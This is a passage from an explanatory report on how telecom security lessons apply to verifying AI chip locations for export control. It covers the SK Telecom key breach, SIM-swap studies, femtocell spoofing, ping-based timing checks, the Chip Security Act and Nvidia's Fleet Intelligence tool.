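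SK Telecom missed an early chance to stop the theft. When a server restarted abnormally in February 2022, the company examined only one of its six logs. Government investigators said the other five would have revealed malware on the home subscriber server. The privacy regulator found that SK Telecom had confirmed at the time that intruders had reached that server, but failed to check for further malware.

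Encrypting the keys would have made a copied database useless without the decryption key, but it might not have been enough on its own. The server uses a Ki whenever a phone connects, so it needs some way to decrypt the keys, and an intruder who controls the server may be able to decrypt them too. Operators can make this harder by doing the authentication calculation inside a separate security module that never releases a key.

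Investigators found no evidence that anyone had cloned a SIM with the stolen keys. They could not rule out earlier leaks, because about two and a half years of logs were missing. SK Telecom strengthened its fraud detection and offered every customer a new card, which is far slower than patching a server.

The regulator fined SK Telecom KRW 134.8 billion (about $97 million), its largest fine to date and roughly $4 for each person affected. SK Telecom accepted "heavy responsibility" but complained that the regulator had not taken its remedies into account, according to CPO Magazine's *SK Telecom Hit With a Record Data Breach Fine Over Cybersecurity Failures*. The regulator also found that the company's chief privacy officer did not know how the affected systems handled personal data. The company's most sensitive database was therefore outside the remit of the person responsible for protecting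 customers' data.

### SIM swapping

A SIM swap leaves the victim's card and key intact. The operator keeps a record of which SIM goes with which phone number, and its staff change that record when a customer loses a phone or needs a new card. A criminal who poses as the customer can get them to move the number to a SIM the criminal controls. Calls and texts then go to the criminal, including the one-time codes that many websites send to confirm a login.

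*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how hard it was for an attacker to move a victim's phone number to a new SIM. The Princeton team opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers and used them for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new one. They played an attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. If they could not answer a security question, they claimed to have forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one.

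| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 |
| T-Mobile | 10 |
| Verizon | 10 |
| Tracfone | 6 |
| US Mobile | 3 |

The assistants succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts, or 78%. They generally had to pass only one check, even after failing several others. At the three large carriers, that check relied on recent calls or payments, which an attacker could manipulate. Tracfone and US Mobile asked nothing that an attacker could manipulate, although an attacker could have answered nearly all their questions from public records. The assistants did not use such records, and all nine successful swaps at these two carriers happened because staff made the change without authenticating the caller. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' computer systems did not require staff to authenticate a caller before changing an account.

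The rates are probably a lower bound for prepaid accounts in 2019, because real criminals can buy personal data and use persuasion, which the assistants were told not to do. They are weaker evidence about monthly contracts, because the team could open only one such account at each of three carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks. Prepaid accounts made up about 21% of American mobile connections at the time.

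A phone number can be worth much more than the service attached to it, because some websites treat the number as proof of identity. In a study of 145 websites, 17 allowed an attacker to take over an account with nothing but a SIM swap. The carriers were protecting the number as part of a phone service, not as a way to prove identity.

Fixing this took years, although it required no new hardware. The team notified the carriers in July 2019, and by January 2020 T-Mobile had stopped using call records to identify customers. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, adopted rules requiring better customer authentication in November 2023, citing the study more than 50 times. Better procedures do little to stop staff from cooperating with criminals, as some did when they took bribes to unlock phones.

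### Who would hold this power over AI chips

An AI accelerator can avoid the weakness that made the SK Telecom breach so serious because its verifier stores only public keys, which cannot be used to impersonate a chip.

This does not guarantee that the private keys exist only in the chips. A chip can generate its own key, but a maker could instead generate the keys on a factory computer and write them into the chips, much as card makers do with SIMs. The keys would then exist outside the chips, at least briefly. The buyer cannot tell from a finished chip which method was used or whether the maker kept a copy of the key. An export authority would have to inspect the factory or trust someone who had.

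*Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes the key in an AI chip as "unextractable". Even if that were true of every chip, the result of a check would still depend on several organisations as well as the key.

| Role | Who fills it now | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signer | Chip designer | Which firmware the chip will run |
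| Certificate authority | Chip designer | Which keys belong to genuine chips |
| Verifier | Cloud customer, or a service acting for one | Which reports to accept |
| Licence issuer | Nobody, for export control | How long a chip may run, if it needs a licence |

The firmware signer and the certificate authority have the most power, and Nvidia holds both roles for its GPUs. Someone who stole the firmware signing key could make altered firmware look official to every chip that trusts that key. If a thief used the certificate authority's key to certify fake chips, revoking the authority's own certificate would stop them, but it would also invalidate honest owners' certificates until the chip designer issued new ones.

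Companies can reduce these risks by splitting a signing key among several custodians. Suppose that three custodians each hold a share, that any two can sign together, and that a thief has an independent 5% chance of compromising each one. The chance of compromising at least two is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

compared with 5% for a key in one place. This overstates the benefit if the same intruder targets all three, as an intelligence agency might. GCHQ had ranked more than 150 email addresses by how useful each seemed. A public log of every certificate would help in a different way, by letting an export authority spot certificates for chips that nobody had manufactured. Web browsers already expect such logs for the certificates that identify websites.

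People act on the verifier's answers, so anyone who controlled it could hide a missing chip or make an honest owner look like a smuggler, even though the verifier does not hold the chips' private keys. Chips also break, move and change hands, so somebody must be able to update the record of which chip belongs to whom, just as operators must be able to issue replacement SIMs.

Lee and colleagues' recommendations to the carriers also apply to this kind of record. They advised limiting what staff can see before a customer authenticates, and refusing repeated attempts or delaying the change by 24 hours while notifying the customer. For AI chips, the software should also refuse any change until the required checks are complete, because a written policy did not stop nine unauthenticated swaps at Tracfone and US Mobile.

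Of the four, a licence issuer would be the most like an operator, because chips would depend on it to keep working. If it failed, honest owners might lose the use of their chips. If someone stole its signing key, smuggled chips might keep running indefinitely. It would therefore need stronger protection than a service that only checks where chips are.

### The signing certificates stolen from Nvidia

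The closest public case to a theft of chip-signing keys is the February 2022 breach of Nvidia. A group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into the company's network, stole employee passwords and proprietary data, and began publishing them. The leak included two code-signing certificates with their private keys, which Nvidia had used to show that Windows software came from Nvidia. Within days, other criminals were using them to sign malware.

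Both certificates had already expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with some old certificates so that old hardware would keep working. An expired Nvidia certificate could therefore still help a malicious driver load. Microsoft and security companies had to block the misuse separately. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen key only if the software that checks the certificate enforces the date.

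These certificates were for Windows software. There is no public sign that the group obtained the keys that certify GPUs or sign their firmware, which a careful company would keep on separate, better-protected equipment. The theft therefore does not show that chip identities were at risk, but criminals were able to reach signing keys inside the company that designs the most widely used AI chips, and those keys were still useful years after they should have stopped working.

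### China's questions about the H20

Exporting a chip adds a problem beyond key theft, since the buyer may distrust the organisation that legitimately holds the keys. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator had asked for explanations and supporting evidence.

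The regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". The first claim was true, as the Chip Security Act had been introduced in May. The second does not show that the H20 contained either technology, because Nvidia could have developed them without building them into that chip.

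Nvidia replied on 5 August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's GPUs have none of these and should not have them. The same day, a senior American official said the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The official was talking about future chips, so both statements could be true, but Chinese buyers had little reason to be reassured.

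An outright denial is also very hard to verify. Nvidia could show Chinese inspectors its designs and source code, but they would still have to confirm that the chips matched. Nvidia can also change what a GPU does by signing new firmware. Owners can refuse updates, but may then miss security fixes. Anyone who buys an updatable chip therefore has to trust what the designer does after the sale, as well as the chip itself.

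Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging local companies from using the H20 for the past few weeks, particularly for government and national security work. By January 2026 China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters attributed the shift to China balancing its need for computing power against its wish to develop its own chips. The security worry may have been sincere, but it was evidently not the only consideration.

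### The Clipper Chip comparison

Nvidia supported its position with the example of the NSA's Clipper Chip, introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption for communications but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which the government kept the information needed to recover each device's key. According to Nvidia, researchers found fundamental flaws, the central store of keys was itself a vulnerability, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence. The government eventually abandoned the chip.

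Nvidia concludes that any kill switch or built-in backdoor creates a single point of failure. It does not object to optional software that users control, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that the comparison is wrong. In CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the advocacy group quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It identifies three differences from Clipper:

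- Location checks could run as a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware.
- The software would not have access to the data being processed, whereas Clipper existed to expose communications.
- Companies would run the process openly, whereas Clipper was a classified programme with secret algorithms.

The second difference is the strongest. Clipper required a central store of secrets that could unlock every device, much like a home subscriber server. A location check needs only the chip's public key and a signed, timed reply, so an attacker who stole the verifier's data could not use it to read a customer's work. Nvidia's argument does apply to usage limits that depend on an outside licence issuer, because the issuer would be a single point from which many chips could be stopped. The bill's text appears to rule out requiring such limits.

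The check could be useful against smugglers even if it runs on software the owner controls. A smuggler could switch the software off, but the authority would treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate. The check therefore does not need to force the chip to answer, which makes it much easier to reconcile with Nvidia's position than a hidden tracker would be.

CAIS Action Fund's assurances about data are weaker. It says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. This version would require a report whenever a security mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs, and would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end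 user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. A foreign buyer might well see the record as the surveillance that the bill's supporters deny.

A later Congress could also repeal an American ban on kill switches. A buyer could inspect open location software and monitor what it sends, but would have to trust that the law would last.

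In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, the dispute is mostly about trust, cost and sales rather than whether the checks would work.

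### Who should run the checks

The Chip Security Act would leave much of the work to companies. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports this approach because the Act would let each company choose a suitable method while the Commerce Department keeps the power to require more. Companies know their products and customers, but they profit from sales that a strict check might prevent. CAIS Action Fund makes this point about the industry, quoting David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

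Responsibility for a chip is also hard to trace through the supply chain. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as a CSET researcher explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET therefore recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That entity could be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

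This is a sensible answer to the conflict between enforcement and sales, but it would need new institutions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that BIS has no accreditation system for third-party auditors and suggests that one could help the agency cover more chips than its own staff can.

A third party would not remove the risk of theft. Gemalto was an independent supplier that hundreds of operators trusted, and GCHQ targeted it partly for that reason. An organisation that knew the location of most exported AI chips would attract similar attention, including from friendly governments. It could limit the damage by keeping the timing records separate from the names of owners, so that an intruder would have to breach both systems to learn who had which chips. SK Telecom's combined network shows why the two systems should also have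 no unnecessary connections.

Certification by BIS would not make the operator neutral in the eyes of a foreign government either. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, if tracking became a condition of an export exemption, even servers at research institutions in Europe or elsewhere in Asia could come within reach of American regulators. A cloud company in an allied country might accept this in return for easier access to chips, much as a mobile operator accepts a foreign SIM card maker, but China would have much less reason to.

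The operator could share control with an allied importing country, for example by letting it run some of the landmark servers and see every query about chips on its territory. Both governments could then compare records, and neither could secretly change a result. Rival governments would probably need more, such as the jointly inspected monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues consider, because each would otherwise have to trust signing keys held in the other's country.

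## Checking where a device is

Mobile operators faced a smaller version of the export authority's problem when they began putting femtocells in customers' homes. Each unit had to stay at the address the customer had registered, but the customer could easily unplug it and pack it in a suitcase.

### Femtocells that had to stay at home

Operators had legal and commercial reasons to care about the address. A femtocell transmits on frequencies the operator is licensed to use in one country, so taking it abroad may break another country's spectrum rules. Borgaonkar, Redon and Seifert (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of the Femtocell Location Verification Techniques*, add that operators need the address to tell emergency services where a caller is and to give government agencies real-time data for lawful interception. Customers can also avoid roaming charges by plugging in a home femtocell while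 travelling.

When a customer first connected a femtocell, the operator stored information about its location in a database, and compared later readings with that record. It could draw on three kinds of evidence:

- The internet address of the customer's broadband connection, which gives a rough idea of where the connection is.
- The neighbouring cells, meaning the ordinary base stations that the femtocell can detect around it.
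- Satellite positioning, from a receiver in the femtocell or in a phone connected to it.

Even honest customers could fail these checks. People often install a femtocell because the mobile signal at home is poor, so the unit may not detect any neighbouring cells. Satellite signals are weak indoors, and some units had no satellite receiver. An operator that required every kind of evidence would have cut off customers who had never moved their units, so in practice operators had to accept whatever was available.

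Borgaonkar and colleagues tested the location checks on two femtocells inside a shielded enclosure. They got past the checks on both without physically tampering with the devices, which worked normally from unregistered locations.

The person holding a femtocell controls its connection and can influence its surroundings, so the operators were wrong to assume that these were reliable evidence of its address. The researchers needed only the access every customer already had. They gained service in the wrong place, which could let a customer avoid roaming charges or hide from the authorities.

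Two units are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that most femtocells then in use were vulnerable. The conclusion was probably right, though, because the weakness lay in the kind of evidence the operators used, not in one maker's mistake. The researchers presented their work at a conference in 2010 and called for additional checks, but there is little sign that the industry treated the matter as urgent. Fifteen years later, KT was still accepting femtocell connections from other operators' networks and from abroad, so it was not applying even a crude check on the internet address.

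### SIM boxes

Criminals can also cheat an operator by using genuine SIMs in a setting the operator doesn't expect. A SIM box is a rack of radio equipment that holds many SIMs and behaves like a bank of phones. Fraudsters have traditionally used it to avoid the fee an operator charges for completing a call from abroad. They carry the call into the country over the internet, and the SIM box then places an ordinary local call to the recipient. The operator receives the local price, and the fraudsters keep most of the difference.

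Small differences in call fees add up quickly. Suppose the fee is 10 cents a minute for an international call and 2 cents for a local one. A box with 100 SIMs, each used five hours a day, carries 30,000 minutes of calls and costs the operator $2,400 a day.

SIM boxes can also send bulk text messages and receive the codes that websites use to confirm new accounts. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at sites around New York City.

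Challenge-response doesn't prevent this fraud, because each SIM is genuine and holds its own Ki. The fraud breaks the assumption that a valid SIM represents one customer with one phone. The fraudster can buy the cards and needs no access to anyone else's device. There is no single fix. Operators look for suspicious patterns, such as many SIMs that stay in one place and make calls all day but hardly ever receive any. They then block those cards, and the fraudster buys more.

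The operator usually has better evidence of a SIM's location than of a femtocell's, because its own base stations pick up the signal. But location does little to identify a SIM box, which is normally in the right country. Some legitimate devices also look suspicious. The SIM in a lift's emergency phone never moves, and a call centre makes mostly outgoing calls. A suspicious pattern therefore gives the operator a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud.

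Some SIM boxes also separate the card from the radio and connect the two over the internet. The network operator then locates the radio, while the card holding the key may be in another city. GSM's authentication exchange does not measure the distance between the card and the radio.

### AI chip smuggling

The stakes are higher for AI chips, and the authority has much less information than a phone operator does. SIMs connect to their operator's network all the time, whereas an exported chip may never communicate with anyone outside the building it is in. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the agency also has very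 few people for the job.

Two cases suggest that chip smuggling is a large business. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. That is about $37,500 a chip. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others. Prosecutors say servers went to an intermediary, which sent them to China. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British security institute, values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion and dates it to 2024 and 2025.

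Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. The shortfall could have innocent explanations, but a location check should reveal this sort of discrepancy.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates the total by combining indictments and investigative reports, which trace chips leaving legitimate supply chains, with evidence from the resale market inside China, such as the number of vendors and the volumes they handle. It then runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation many times with different plausible values for each uncertain figure. The resulting range reflects the uncertainty in those figures, but it can't account for smuggling that left no trace in either kind of evidence.

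The routes also vary. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, maps purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

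A chip's presence in China does not by itself show that anyone broke the law. In December 2025 the American government said it would allow exports of some chips there, including the H200. An authority therefore needs a record of where each chip is allowed to be, as well as a way to check where it is. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. Even a device that is where it should be can serve the wrong people, as a SIM box can.

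### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification uses the time a message takes to travel, which is much harder to falsify than the location a device reports. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The server does all the timing, so the check does not depend on any clock in the chip or the data centre. The random number prevents the chip from preparing its reply in advance.

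The signal has to make the journey twice, so if the round trip takes a time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in ordinary optical fibre and about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms) therefore limits the distance to the device to 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km at the fibre speed, or 1,500 km at the vacuum speed.

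| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, at fibre speed | Farthest the chip can be, at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The vacuum column is safer to use. Radio links and some newer kinds of fibre carry signals at close to vacuum speed, so a limit that assumes ordinary fibre could be too small, but using the vacuum speed more than doubles the circle's area.

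Real replies are slower than either column suggests. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the server, but the cable between them takes a 600 km route. The signal spends 6 ms in the fibre there and back, and if the chip takes another 1 ms to sign, the reply arrives after 7 ms. If the server assumes the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, it can conclude only that the chip is within 1,050 km. It could subtract the signing time to get a tighter limit, but if it subtracted too much, the chip might be outside that limit. Leaving the signing time in makes the limit looser but ensures that the chip is within it.

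Network congestion has the same effect, since it can only slow a reply down. The server can therefore send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding congestion, the chance of at least one fast reply in 44 attempts is 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99%.

### Which chips a timed reply can clear

Whether 1,050 km is good enough depends on how far away the nearest prohibited country is. An authority mostly wants to know whether a chip could be in such a country, so it doesn't need the chip's exact location. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is roughly 1,900 km away. If a chip's reply reaches a Singapore server within 12 ms of the request, the chip must be within 1,800 km, which rules out Hainan even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in nearby Johor, Malaysia, should pass easily.

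Location is much harder to check in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived in under a millisecond, and signing the reply might take most of that time. The authority could narrow down the location by adding servers in other directions, because the chip has to be inside every server's circle and the overlap may be much smaller than any single circle. It could also put a server very close to the data centre, but then somebody has to protect that server and make sure it isn't moved.

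According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report, CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in about 0.2 ms, so achieving that accuracy leaves almost no time for signing or indirect cable routes. Even 20-mile accuracy would not distinguish two data centres in the same city. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports tracking, said at the December hearing that chips should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Ping-based checks are accurate enough for that in most places, but not near every border.

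The holder of a chip can delay its reply to a server, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may mean that the chip has gone to China, that the network is congested or that the server is too far away to confirm the chip's location. This leaves owners to show where their chips are, which is sensible because honest owners have good reason to help their chips answer quickly.

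### What timing fixes, and why the key still matters

The holder of a femtocell controlled the connection that its address depended on, and could influence the neighbouring cells and satellite signals that the device detected. A ping-based check relies instead on a landmark server, which times the chip's reply itself. Sending the traffic by a longer route only makes the chip look farther away. IAPS acknowledges that timing is much less precise than satellite positioning, but considers it precise enough for export controls and much harder to falsify. AI Frontiers also notes that satellite positioning doesn't suit data centres.

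Timing can also detect SIM boxes that keep the card and radio in different places. If the card is in another city, its answer has to travel from there, and a strict enough time limit would reveal the distance. A timed, signed reply therefore shows how far away the key is.

However, locating the key locates the chip only while the key exists in that chip and nowhere else. Someone with a copy of the key near the landmark server could return a correct signature in time, and the server could not detect that the chip was elsewhere. The 2025 attacks on server processors suggest that a determined chip holder might be able to copy the key.

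More precise timing does not fix this weakness, because the reply would be fast and would pass every test the server can apply. Spending money on protecting the key, or on detecting when two machines use it, would probably improve the system more than spending it on improving accuracy from 100 km to 30 km.

### CSET's assessment

CSET published the most direct study of these trade-offs in September 2026. It judged location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that ping-based checks and physical inspections were the most feasible. It found ping-based checks more robust than other forms of geolocation, inventory-management tools, video inspections and inspections of chips that owners mail in.

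The four criteria often conflict. Satellite positioning is accurate, but the femtocell study shows that it offers little security when the holder controls the receiver's surroundings. Mailing a chip to an inspector gives good evidence that the chip exists, but an owner can't do this every week with thousands of working GPUs. A timed reply is less accurate than satellite positioning, but the server can repeat the check as often as needed, and the holder cannot make the chip appear closer to the server than it is.

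CSET recommends a centralised ping system, with inspections to follow up its leads. It expects pings to be more cost-effective than inspections alone and to scale better as the number of chips grows. That is plausible, because an extra chip adds a few messages, whereas an extra data centre adds another trip for an inspector.

However, it recommends that regulators first let each responsible entity choose its own method, instead of requiring pings immediately. Companies could then develop and test different approaches, and BIS could later require the best of them or keep the choice open. A test period gives smugglers time to look for the weakest option, but requiring a system that nobody has tried to defeat may be worse. The Berlin team found the faults in femtocell checks after operators had put the units in people's homes. A test period would be much more useful if BIS paid independent teams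 to attack each method while it was still easy to change.

CSET cautiously favours location verification overall. It says the method would be possible at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, would generate leads and would impose costs on smugglers, but has significant shortcomings that limit its net value and have received too little attention.

Location checks have limited accuracy. They also don't show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News notes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running regional services for an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same result in both cases. Like a SIM box, the chip would be in the right country and its identity would be genuine.

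The same article makes a weaker objection when it argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. A ping system only checks whether a working chip answered quickly enough, so it doesn't need to follow chips through the supply chain or know how a data centre is laid out. But the reply is useful only if the authority knows who owns the chip and where it should be, and keeping that record accurate through several resales could easily be harder than running the ping servers.

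### Turning leads into inspections

An example shows why CSET talks about leads. Suppose an authority checks 50,000 exported chips, of which smugglers have taken 500. None of the smuggled chips reply, and 2% of the remaining 49,500 also fail to reply because of repairs, network faults or shutdowns. The authority's list of chips that didn't reply then contains 500 smuggled chips and 990 others, so only about one in three chips on the list was smuggled.

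Waiting for repeated failures would shorten the list. If honest failures were independent, fewer than one of the 49,500 chips would fail three checks in a row. But they are not independent, since a data centre that closes for refurbishment will miss every check until it reopens. The authority would still have to ask the owner what had happened, and sometimes inspect the site.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 10% of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector asks to see 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The result is much the same for a site with 1,000 chips or 20,000. It holds only if the inspector picks the chips and the owner has no time to replace the missing ones.

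Rehman's main complaint about the Chip Security Act is that it allows predictable audits. The version that the House committee passed lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable mechanisms, and periodic audits do not have to be random. An owner who knows the date can bring in the right equipment or move the wrong equipment elsewhere beforehand. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. The smuggler who set up chips in Malaysia for inspectors and then shipped them to China needed to have them in place only on the day of the inspection.

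Pings and inspections cover each other's gaps fairly well. A monthly ping would probably have shown within weeks that the Malaysian chips had stopped answering, although it could not have brought them back. An inspector can check whether the machine that answers is the right one, which a timed reply cannot establish if someone has copied the key. The authority could then refuse the buyer's next order and investigate the reseller, and most of the harm to smugglers would come from these steps.

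### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. In July, legislators moved to put it and two other export-control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described this as a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China.

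It has come much closer to becoming law in the last few weeks. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. Congress still had to release and pass the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

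The Act could pass without requiring ping-based checks. Newsroom America lists inspections, company statements and ping-based signals as the ways to comply under the draft, and calls pings the toughest. (The draft calls the company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to signed reports from a chip.) Rehman notes that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and treats any one as enough. A company could therefore only have to take an occasional inventory.

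The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the President signs the bill this December, the checks might not be compulsory until December 2027. Rehman considers this far too slow and says the original version had shorter deadlines. A year doesn't seem excessive for building a system that has to work in dozens of countries, but chips that leave the country before then may be harder to add to the system.

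That version also calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the industry association's doubts and Representative Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances could both affect what the department demands. Foster gave that account to MIT Technology Review, and it is only his own memory of private conversations.

Transformer reports a demonstration of timed, signed replies on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is better evidence than either statement. The basic method therefore works on hardware already in use. The demonstration does not establish that the method would work for every chip an exporter sells, across every network, or against an owner who wanted to defeat it. The industry association has a reasonable point if it means that whole task, but it would be hard to argue now that companies cannot start.

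### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further in public than it had in private, announcing that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The software is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia first promoted it largely as a way for customers to monitor the health of their own machines.

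The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its GPUs for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays. This resembles the ping-based checks that CSET prefers, although Nvidia's announcement does not give enough detail to tell how strict its distance limits are. Data that a server reports about itself, however, is closer to the evidence operators collected from femtocells than to a timed reply.

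It is also unclear how many of Nvidia's chips the tool covers. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chips and no total for its GPUs in use, so the 100,000 figure cannot be turned into a percentage. It also reports Nvidia as saying that the tool's signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s can produce signed reports too, but if Fleet Intelligence does not use those reports, it would not cover many of the older chips that smugglers have already moved.

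Nvidia said it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery and apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. BIS issued those rules in November 2026 to stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. They require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. The rules concern who uses a chip as well as where it is, so they address a part of the problem that checking location cannot.

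Honest companies will bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was worried about "vilifying an entire region" but was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. A cheap, reliable location check could be worthwhile for such companies if it replaced some of the paperwork, but less so if regulators simply added it to the existing requirements.

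Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. Its strongest sanction is presumably to stop selling to that company, which should work well against a business that needs new chips every year. It will have much less effect on a shell company that planned to place only one order.

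## Limits on how a device may be used

A usage limit could still affect a smuggler who never places a second order, because the chip would enforce it after the sale. Mobile operators have long used such a limit, the network lock, on phones. It is also called the SIM lock, although it is in the handset.

Every IMSI begins with digits that identify the home operator, so a locked phone can read them from the SIM and refuse a card from another operator. When the customer has finished paying, the operator can release the lock. The operator identifies the phone by its IMEI, a number that belongs to the handset rather than the subscriber.

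### Unlocking phones from inside the operator

The American carrier AT&T used the lock to protect its money. It subsidised phones that cost hundreds of dollars, or sold them in instalments, and a customer with an unlocked phone could move to another operator and stop paying.

A scheme to exploit this began in 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. Muhammad Fahd contacted an AT&T call centre employee in Washington state through Facebook and offered money for unlocking phones that did not qualify. He also asked the employee to recruit colleagues. The recruits set up fake businesses and wrote false invoices to make the bribes look like income. An earlier Department of Justice statement alleges that Fahd at first sent the employees batches of IMEIs, and that they unlocked the phones themselves.

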